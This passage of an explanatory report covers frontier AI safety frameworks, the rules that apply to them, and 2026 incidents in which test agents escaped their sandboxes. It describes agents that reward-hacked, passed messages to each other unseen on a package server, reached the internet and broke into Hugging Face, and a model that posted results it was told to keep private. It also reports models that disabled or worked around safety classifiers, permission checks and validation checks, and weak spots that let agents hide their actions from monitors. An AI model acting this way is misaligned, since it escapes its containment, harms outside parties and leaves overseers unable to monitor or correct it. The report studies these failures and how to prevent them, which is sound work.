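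A rival's release could also influence a decision without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. This step has fewer conditions than a formal adjustment, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge it publicly.

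Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind has made its whole policy partly conditional, writing that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

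Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework otherwise resembles OpenAI's. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions, and uses early-warning tests to detect models approaching them. The September 2025 version requires a safety case review before the external release of a model that has reached one of these levels. The company extended the review to large-scale internal deployment for models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

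### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's beta. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and paired each level of capability with safeguards. If a model's abilities required stronger safeguards than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training until it had added them. At first the only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe with AI.

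This promise was stronger than OpenAI's rule at the High level, which mostly restricts release. It also covered training, so it could have left the company that made it behind its rivals.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, where the company publishes goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, where it assesses the danger from its models and explains how its safeguards address that danger. Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

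Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those that stopped would be unable to study the most capable models. Anthropic also argued that testing had turned out to be less conclusive than it had hoped. Tests could show that a model was no longer clearly safe without showing that it was dangerous, which made a sharp threshold hard to apply. Some of the strongest protections, especially against theft by governments, might also be impossible for any company to provide alone.

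Critics answered that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back most, which is when it is level with its rivals or behind them. The new condition releases Anthropic from the promise in that case. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he welcomed the emphasis on public risk reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

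Another problem with Anthropic's main reason is that every other developer can use it too. If each continues because the others would, none of them stops, even if all would prefer to. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. That may be true, but Anthropic earns a great deal of money if people believe it, so the company is a poor judge of the question.

The testing problem is harder for the critics to dismiss. A fixed threshold protects against launch pressure only if tests can show whether a model has crossed it. When the results are ambiguous, staff still have to make a judgement in launch week, and an unconditional pledge to pause gives them a strong incentive to conclude that the model is below the threshold. A Risk Report at least lets the company describe the uncertainty without triggering an automatic stop.

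Anthropic has still slowed down since it changed the policy. It held back Mythos, which fits the new condition because the company believed it was ahead. It also postponed its next pretraining run, but Amodei said it would resume when the company itself was confident in its security and alignment, and outsiders have no threshold they can use to check that.

### What the law requires

Companies could once rewrite or ignore their frontier safety policies with little legal risk. That is changing in Europe and parts of the United States, but most of the new duties concern disclosure and let companies choose their own release conditions.

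The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which include the most capable models, must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on sale before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

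Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Each signatory writes a safety framework that defines which risks it will accept, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. With some exceptions, it must also bring in independent outside evaluators. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It comes closer than the American laws to setting a release condition, because signatories commit not to proceed if they find the risk unacceptable by their own criteria.

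California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, release a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. A developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so a voluntary rule becomes enforceable once a company includes it in its framework. The law does not require an outside audit. A company can still revise its framework in the week of a launch, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

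OpenAI keeps its legal document separate from its voluntary one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is its published framework for California and the public summary of its framework for the EU. At the release, OpenAI (2026) described the voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. This separation may limit what a regulator can enforce, since a promise that appears only in the voluntary document is not obviously part of the framework that California's law requires OpenAI to follow.

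The legal document is broader in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. For cyberattacks, the highest tier in the legal document repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. Instead, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong.

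New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developer registration begins in November 2026. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Older laws can also apply to a company's safety promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges in part that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over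 a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the court accepts the state's argument, a company could face penalties for describing its safeguards inaccurately even if no AI law required those safeguards.

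## Checking a model during training and internal use

Most of the conditions in OpenAI's 2025 framework applied at release. The legal framework OpenAI published in May 2026 applied its risk process to models released to outsiders, but only "in some cases" to models used internally.

Such rules assume that a model does little harm before customers get it. That was roughly true of early chatbots, which only produced text for a researcher to read. An agent in training runs code and uses tools, often for hours without supervision, so a gap in its test environment can give it access to other people's computers. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aircraft crashing onto people on the ground during a test flight.

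Staff and intruders are also a danger. Researchers often work with versions that lack the public product's safeguards, and a malicious employee could use one to mount a cyberattack or steal the model. Companies also use current models to write the code that trains the next ones. A model that altered experimental results could mislead researchers about its successor, which would be much harder to notice than a break-in.

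In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had ignored an instruction to keep benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved the safeguards and then let staff use it again. No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model, and doing so slowed the company's research. But according to Transformer, the public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

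### The Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, also in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, as is usual in capability tests. The research model drove most of the attack. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so a check before public release would not have covered it.

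OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents still needed software packages, which they downloaded through a shared internal server. They found flaws in this server, used it to exchange messages, and eventually reached the internet through it. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In an independent investigation with METR, Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

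OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Earlier training may have encouraged it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one case an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

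OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on the package server and, by 26 May, reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed both at around that time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the server and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
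| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the break-in, took the server offline and blocked the flaws they knew of |
| 7–9 July | Reached the internet again and found a new flaw | Restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed a break-in, to ask as a customer whether its data was affected |
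| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Investigated a new alert, stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI made the connection 55 days after agents used the server to reach the internet, 23 days after the June alert and a week after the attack ended. It had enough warning from its tools. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, and the on-call staff traced it to the right test.

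An internal team had seen the messages in May and the on-call staff had seen them in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board. They repaired the server as if it had an ordinary software flaw. Two days after taking it offline, OpenAI restarted cyber tests with a research model that had trained while the message board existed. Agents had internet access again the next day.

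Stopping the models also took time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint still running. To halt a model in an emergency, a company needs to know where every copy is.

Customers had better protection than OpenAI's research systems did. OpenAI's products use an automated reviewer to check agents' actions. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on some of the records from the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a test built after the incident, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. These results suggest that OpenAI could have reduced the risk with tools it already had, though it would still have needed to run some tests without them to measure the models' full capabilities.

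### Incidents at other companies

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, both companies and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months late. Cohere, another AI developer, told The Vanguard USA that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

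Many incidents are less dramatic than a break-in. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents. In one, from October 2025, a model could not find a source for an answer, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite it. In April 2026 an agent in a group that was struggling to share files put them on the public internet and sent the others a link. Both models took shortcuts to finish ordinary tasks, which a developer would miss if it tested only whether a model could carry out a cyberattack.

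Outsiders depend on developers to report such cases. California's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are private and the law sets no minimum standard for their content. The commentator Mackenzie Arnold argued that even the Hugging Face attack would seemingly not count as a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

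### Two pauses in training

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. After the attack, it had also stopped models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and it let jobs resume only after checking each one. Many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for more secure environments in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment work so that the pause would delay that work less.

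A new rule about alerts may prove more useful than the pause. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. If a serious breach seemed likely, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not. In June, on-call staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to establish that continuing was safe.

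OpenAI estimated that the wider monitoring added 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered. False alarms also slow down researchers, who may have to stop a harmless experiment when staff can't work out quickly enough what an agent is doing.

On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

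OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September result is better evidence than this replay, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the July attack in mind and could expect them to recognise it. But the September breach was much simpler than an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents.

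Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their environments, and it fixed the new flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

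According to InfoCom, OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, whereas Anthropic said no incident had prompted its later decision to delay pretraining.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI now requires safety reviews before internal deployment and before external deployment. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

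In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet know how well aligned a model is, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It has concluded that nobody should currently train a frontier model with live internet access, and it cuts its whole research cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continually look for ways out of the cluster.

Those restrictions would make a model useless to staff. In internal deployment, it may have access to the internet, company messages and code, so OpenAI has to depend more on alignment and on controls over what the model may do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user asked it not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat system. The agent had applied the request to the monitoring system's notifications as well. A sandbox gives little protection against a mistake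 like this, because the agent needs access to company systems to do its work.

An earlier review can save time because engineers who find a problem during research can change the training before anyone has planned a launch around the model. It can also cause delays when reviewers want evidence that takes weeks to collect.

The reviews between stages would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, however, because the model responsible was still in the research stage. To cover that stage, OpenAI also needs a check before it starts or continues a training run.

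### What a safety case for training must argue

That check is meant to be a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

If a company wants to train a model on programming tasks for another month, its safety case has to state what could go wrong during that month, what would prevent it, and why the evidence is good enough to go ahead. A list of passed tests would not be enough. OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 cover alignment, containment and monitoring.

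On alignment, the company has to argue that training won't teach the model to cheat. It should remove tasks that reward cheating, check the training data both by hand and with agents, and penalise attempts to hack the test environment. It should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if that rate reaches a set level. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the programs that grade the model should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If they did, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would lose one of their best ways of detecting bad intentions.

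A company's argument that it can contain a model has to assume that alignment training fails. The company should let checkpoints from the training run attack the sandbox, the systems around it and every service the model can reach. In July, OpenAI's sandboxes depended on a package server that the agents could attack, a weakness that a test of the sandbox alone could have missed.

Monitoring also has to work when containment fails. OpenAI recommends records that agents cannot alter and live monitoring that catches as many misaligned actions as possible. These protections must be independent of one another, or an agent that defeats one may defeat the rest. In July, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool.

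According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines say that several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, and that each should be able to veto the run. The reviewers could include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

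By November 2026 OpenAI had begun to enforce part of this with software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that runs agents must be linked to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job still has permission to use a model, and it can cut off further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. Control Room would have helped in July, when OpenAI needed days to shut down the research model's family, but a person or monitor still has to give the instruction to stop.

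OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it does not expect them to be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants any time soon. It attributes this to the new complexity that appears at each level of AI capability. Aircraft engineers can test a part thousands of times to estimate how often it will fail, but developers can't test a model in every situation it might encounter. The next model may also fail in ways the last one did not.

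The evidence about alignment is hard to interpret even for one model. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they recognise a test. Test scores still helped OpenAI compare models, but they did not give a reliable rate of misbehaviour. Evidence from real use is also incomplete, because monitors miss some failures and rare ones may take months to appear.

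The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a run could satisfy them and still produce a model that is unsafe to deploy. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted the guidelines would be enough but thought full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice. OpenAI's managers judge the company's safety cases, though four outside organisations agreed in November to begin assessing its models in training and internal use.

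### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating business over the attack. It brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading and unlawful business conduct, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. No court has tested the allegations.

The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The California Attorney General blames a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and obstructed his investigation by refusing to give details of other incidents.

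According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, which could be anything from a misplaced file to an attack on another company. OpenAI has separately told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The two figures are compatible because one incident can affect several organisations.

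OpenAI objected that the lawsuit singles it out over an industry-wide problem and defended its response to the attack. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also contradicted the state's claim of obstruction, saying the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

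OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which supports the allegation that it missed warnings. The complaint and the report differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's account, it learned of this only when Hugging Face informed it. In the report, OpenAI traced the discovery to its own alert on 19 July and wrote that it had contacted Hugging Face the next day, although Hugging Face had by then announced the break-in publicly.

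The claim about growth is harder to prove because it is about why staff let the tests continue. Restarting them two days after a break-in looks hasty, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board and may have thought they had fixed the problem. Internal messages about the decision would be better evidence than the dates. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's argument that the technical problem is common, but they do not explain why its staff let the test run after the June alert.

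The state is seeking an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, and financial penalties. If it wins, a court could require OpenAI to keep some of the controls it has adopted voluntarily since July.

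## Fitting safety tests into a release window

After staff start using a model, the company tests it again before releasing it to outside users, often with a launch date already planned. The next model may follow within weeks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and its card for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated three weeks later, though work on the two may have overlapped.

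In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. The cycle is hard to schedule because each fix changes the model that the first tests measured.

### What a company can prepare before the model exists

A company can do much of the slow work before it has a checkpoint to test. It can write the tasks, recruit experts, build secure computing environments and decide which scores would count as dangerous. It can also run the tests on the previous model to find broken tasks and get baseline scores.

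In its November 2026 guidance, *Building strong safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists the three steps that Anthropic would have developers put first: define what they want to measure before testing, check automatic graders against human judgement, and report the statistical uncertainty. The first two fit well into the months before a release window.

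Staff cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so an automatic grader, usually another language model, marks them. Experts can check the grader before the new model is ready by marking a few hundred of the previous model's answers by hand and comparing the results. If the grader misses a fifth of the answers that the experts consider harmful, engineers still have time to improve it. A company that discovers this in launch week has to distrust its scores or mark the answers again.

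Companies also need to work on the test environment early. Ryan reports that after Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the company paused many evaluations that gave models internet access and began monitoring the remaining web-search tests live.

Some safety testing has to wait for the new model, because nobody knows which jailbreaks will work on it and it may be too capable for the tests the company prepared. Anthropic had the second problem when it tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated targets instead of people. Building a better test can take longer than the release window,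 so it helps to prepare harder tests in advance.

### Automatic tests, expert tests and repeats

Automatic tests suit questions a company wants to ask of every checkpoint. OpenAI keeps fixed sets of tasks that test for known failures, such as attacking systems outside the assigned task, and compares the results across models. It also tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning, so a fault can show up weeks before the release window opens. Starting such tests takes little staff time. In late 2024 an Anthropic employee launched a thousand copies of a model on simulated hacking tasks with one click, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*.

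Large automated tests can detect big changes between models. Anthropic built one with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If we treat the scenarios as independent, each of the two lower figures has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Mythos 5.2 clearly improved on Mythos 5.1, but its difference from Opus 5.5 is within the margin of error.

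Experts have to grade tests that have no answer key. In Anthropic's 16-hour biology trial of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In passages that thezvi quotes, the experts also found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how novel its ideas were. A multiple-choice biology test would have missed both weaknesses, which matter for judging whether the model could help someone design a new weapon.

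The company must then decide which results still hold for the final version. A test of dangerous capability can carry over if the earlier checkpoint was at least as capable. Results on refusals, jailbreaks and honesty are less likely to carry over, because a little more training or a change to the product's instructions can alter them. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did better when Anthropic tested it with the safety instructions used on its chat site. The final round of tests should therefore include the instructions and misuse classifiers that customers will get. Anthropic says the results in this card come from the final versions unless it notes otherwise.

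### Three weeks compared with one

A hypothetical company that can run 100 agents at once might divide its release window like this:

| Days | Three-week schedule | One-week schedule | Loss in the shorter schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Run all automatic tests on a near-final checkpoint, including a version without refusal training | Run the same tests on days 1 and 2, with fewer repeats | Evidence about rarer failures |
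| 3–9 | Run a biology trial; have specialists attack the safeguards | Attack the safeguards on days 2 and 3; reuse the last model's biology trial | Direct evidence of uplift; jailbreaks that take a week to find |
| 8–10 | Fix faults and freeze the final version | Fix faults on day 4 | Fixes that need substantial retraining |
| 11–17 | Repeat the automatic tests; run long agent tasks; retry the attacks | Repeat the most important tests on days 5 and 6 | Most long tasks; many of the faults that the fixes introduced |
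| 18–19 | Read transcripts, settle disputed results and finish the system card | Do this on the evening of day 6 | Careful reading of odd results |
| 20–21 | Hold the safety review, with a day in reserve | Hold the review on day 7 | Time to request another test |

Outside evaluators would also need access during these weeks. Even the longer schedule works only if the company has already recruited its biologists and checked its graders.

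The shorter schedule does the most harm by cutting time for the second round of tests. Suppose specialists find a serious jailbreak on day 3 and engineers patch it on day 4. The specialists then have two days, instead of the week the longer schedule would allow, to look for a way around the patch and repeat the other necessary tests. If they don't find one, the company can't tell whether the patch is strong or the search was too short.

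A company can also shorten the schedule for a model that is less capable than one it has already tested. In May 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was not more capable than its most capable model. In July, it compared Claude Opus 5 with the more capable Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Such comparisons let the company avoid repeating some of the hardest capability tests, but a less capable model can still behave worse. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it rated the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, even though Sonnet 5 was less capable than the company's best model.

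thezvi accepted that companies releasing models frequently can hardly avoid relying on the previous model's safety assessment, but worried that they could dismiss each change as small and, as the changes add up, keep using an argument long after it had stopped being credible. An occasional full assessment that doesn't rely on the previous conclusion would reduce this risk.

### How many clean runs a rare failure requires

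Long tasks suffer most when the schedule shrinks, because a company needs many runs to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, so the bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If 300 runs show no failures, the bound is about 1 in 100, because a model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without one. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

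While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases starting other agents with those checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% (1 in 10,000) of monitored completions. If a model failed on exactly 1 run in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million customer tasks a day would produce about 100.

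With 100 agents running at once, 30,000 runs take 300 rounds. At half an hour each, that is 150 hours, or about six days. At eight hours each, it is 2,400 hours, or 100 days. The two schedules leave seven days and two days for repeating tests on the final version, so they support very different claims:

| Test on the final version | Half-hour tasks | Eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in 7 days | 33,600 | 2,100 |
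| Bound if none fails | 1 in 11,200 | 1 in 700 |
| Runs in 2 days | 9,600 | 600 |
| Bound if none fails | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 200 |

These figures assume that the computers do nothing else and never break down. They also assume that the tests find no failures. After one failure, the company would need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same bound of 1 in 10,000.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. If the 30,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 300 times, the company learns a lot about those scenarios but little about others. If the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the company has only 100 independent observations, and the bound is about 3%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides a real example of related failures. Anthropic first found three break-ins to outside systems after scanning about 141,000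 test transcripts, or roughly one for every 47,000. It later found a fourth. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, with the same kind of misconfigured internet access, so dividing incidents by transcripts gives a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere.

The 3/*n* rule also holds only if the company notices every failure. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access, including those of the fourth incident. If a grader catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, and the company needs 50,000 clean runs instead of 30,000 to reach the same bound.

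More computers would shorten the work without reducing its cost. To finish 30,000 eight-hour runs in a week, a company would have to run about 1,430 agents at once, and it would still pay for 240,000 hours of agent time. It can avoid much of that cost by restarting saved tasks from just before a risky decision. OpenAI does something similar when it resamples an agent's work from a fixed context and has another language model simulate the tools. If half an hour after the restart is enough to see the failure, the test takes 100 agents about six days instead of 100. The shorter test will miss failures that depend on what the new model would have done in the first seven and a half hours.

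Independent safeguards reduce the number of runs even more. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous action in at most 1 task in 100, and a monitor misses at most 1 such action in 100. A dangerous action would then get through in at most 1 task in 10,000. The company could support each bound with 95% confidence by running about 300 trials without a failure, or 600 in total, though its confidence that both bounds hold would be closer to 90%. The saving disappears if the monitor misses the actions the model is most likely to attempt.

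OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which change a task repeatedly to provoke misbehaviour. They have found models removing validation checks, using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This search can find a rare fault in far fewer runs than random sampling, and the company can then add the fault to its automatic tests. The search does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the auditor chooses situations where failure is likely.

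Companies also save effort by testing what a model can do before testing what it is inclined to do. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic first tested whether the model could deceive its evaluators, to decide how much time to spend testing whether it would. A model that cannot carry out a harmful plan needs less testing for its willingness to try.

### Reports of rushed testing in 2024 and 2025

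Critics have accused OpenAI of leaving too little time for safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. It published the model's system card in August, almost three months after the release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless".

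The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had limited some specialised tests to older models. In these tests, engineers give a model extra training on a dangerous subject to find out what a determined user could get from it. The safety report for o3-mini reported that the older GPT-4o could solve one biological task after such training, but gave no result for newer models. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then developed further.

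OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, The Decoder reported.

Automation can explain part of the reduction in testing time from months to days, because OpenAI had more automatic tests in 2025 than when it was preparing GPT-4. It explains less of the time saved on expert trials and extra training, which need people and specially collected data. Outsiders could not check how similar the checkpoints were. OpenAI could have addressed this by repeating a few important tests on the final version and publishing both sets of scores.

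Other system cards were late or missing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies may have run their tests, but a hospital or software company choosing a model during those weeks could not read the results, and outside researchers could not point out a missing test before the public had access.

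Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Mint in late 2024 that without hard constraints, a company could easily persuade itself that it had to cut testing "a little bit short" to stay in the race.

California's law now requires large developers to publish information when they release a new frontier model. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for that law and the EU's code of practice. Under this framework, it uses outside evaluators, and their findings contribute to its launch decisions. Neither the law nor the code sets how long a company's own tests must take, but the code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, which is longer than the three-week schedule above.

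OpenAI has also become more willing to wait. It postponed GPT-6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Delaying a planned launch is better evidence of this willingness than a promise to test carefully. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so its new safety requirements have not stopped frequent releases.

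### Why good scores can mislead

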